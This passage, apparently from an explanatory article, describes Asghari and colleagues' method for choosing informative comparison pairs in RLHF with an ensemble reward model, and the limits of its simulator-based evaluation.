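4. The language model trains on the updated reward, and the next round begins.

The reward model uses an ensemble of 100 small networks that share one large base to estimate how informative a pair would be. Each network predicts the probability that the judge will prefer the first reply, and the system picks the pair for which these predictions vary most.

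Suppose half the networks give the first reply a 90% chance of being preferred and the other half give it 10%. The average is 50%, but the networks disagree strongly, so an answer will show which half is closer to the truth. If all 100 networks predict 50% for another pair, they agree that the replies are equally good and would learn little from a person's answer. A rule that selected pairs only by how close the average is to 50% would rate both pairs the same.

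In one example, the task is to classify a comment about water in food as positive or negative. The least informative pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair is "positive" and "Neutral."

Christiano and colleagues used nearly the same rule in 2017 with three networks, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing questions at random. Asghari and colleagues use many more networks and add a fixed random component to each, which helps keep their predictions different until there are enough answers for them to agree. They don't test how much each change contributes.

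Part of the tenfold saving comes from updating both models after every batch, which keeps the questions focused on the kind of replies the model currently writes. A version with these updates but randomly chosen pairs still did much better than the standard approach, though not as well as the full method.

With frequent updates, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. The training signal for a reply is p − ½, where p is the predicted probability that the judge prefers that reply to another. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to this signal, which prevented the collapse without slowing learning.

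They also predict, by extrapolating from fitted curves, that a million comparisons would be as effective as a billion under the standard approach.

All the answers came from a simulator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger language model, that others had trained on real human feedback. It scored both replies and then picked one at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, which the new reward model also assumes. The simulator's standards stayed fixed and fatigue didn't affect it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the saving would hold with real annotators, who are less consistent. The simulator also judged the final results on 1,000 new prompts, so the win rates measure how well the model's replies matched the simulator's preferences, not people's.

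It also answered immediately. At 64 answers per round, 20,000 comparisons allow about 310 rounds of updates, each using questions chosen after the previous round. If people answered only occasionally, the system would have to wait between rounds or keep training on old answers. Asghari and colleagues tested neither option.

Even when people answer quickly, the method can choose only among replies that the language model has already written. Similarly, if a robot has never left the first room, the system has no clips of the third room to show people, however well it picks its questions.
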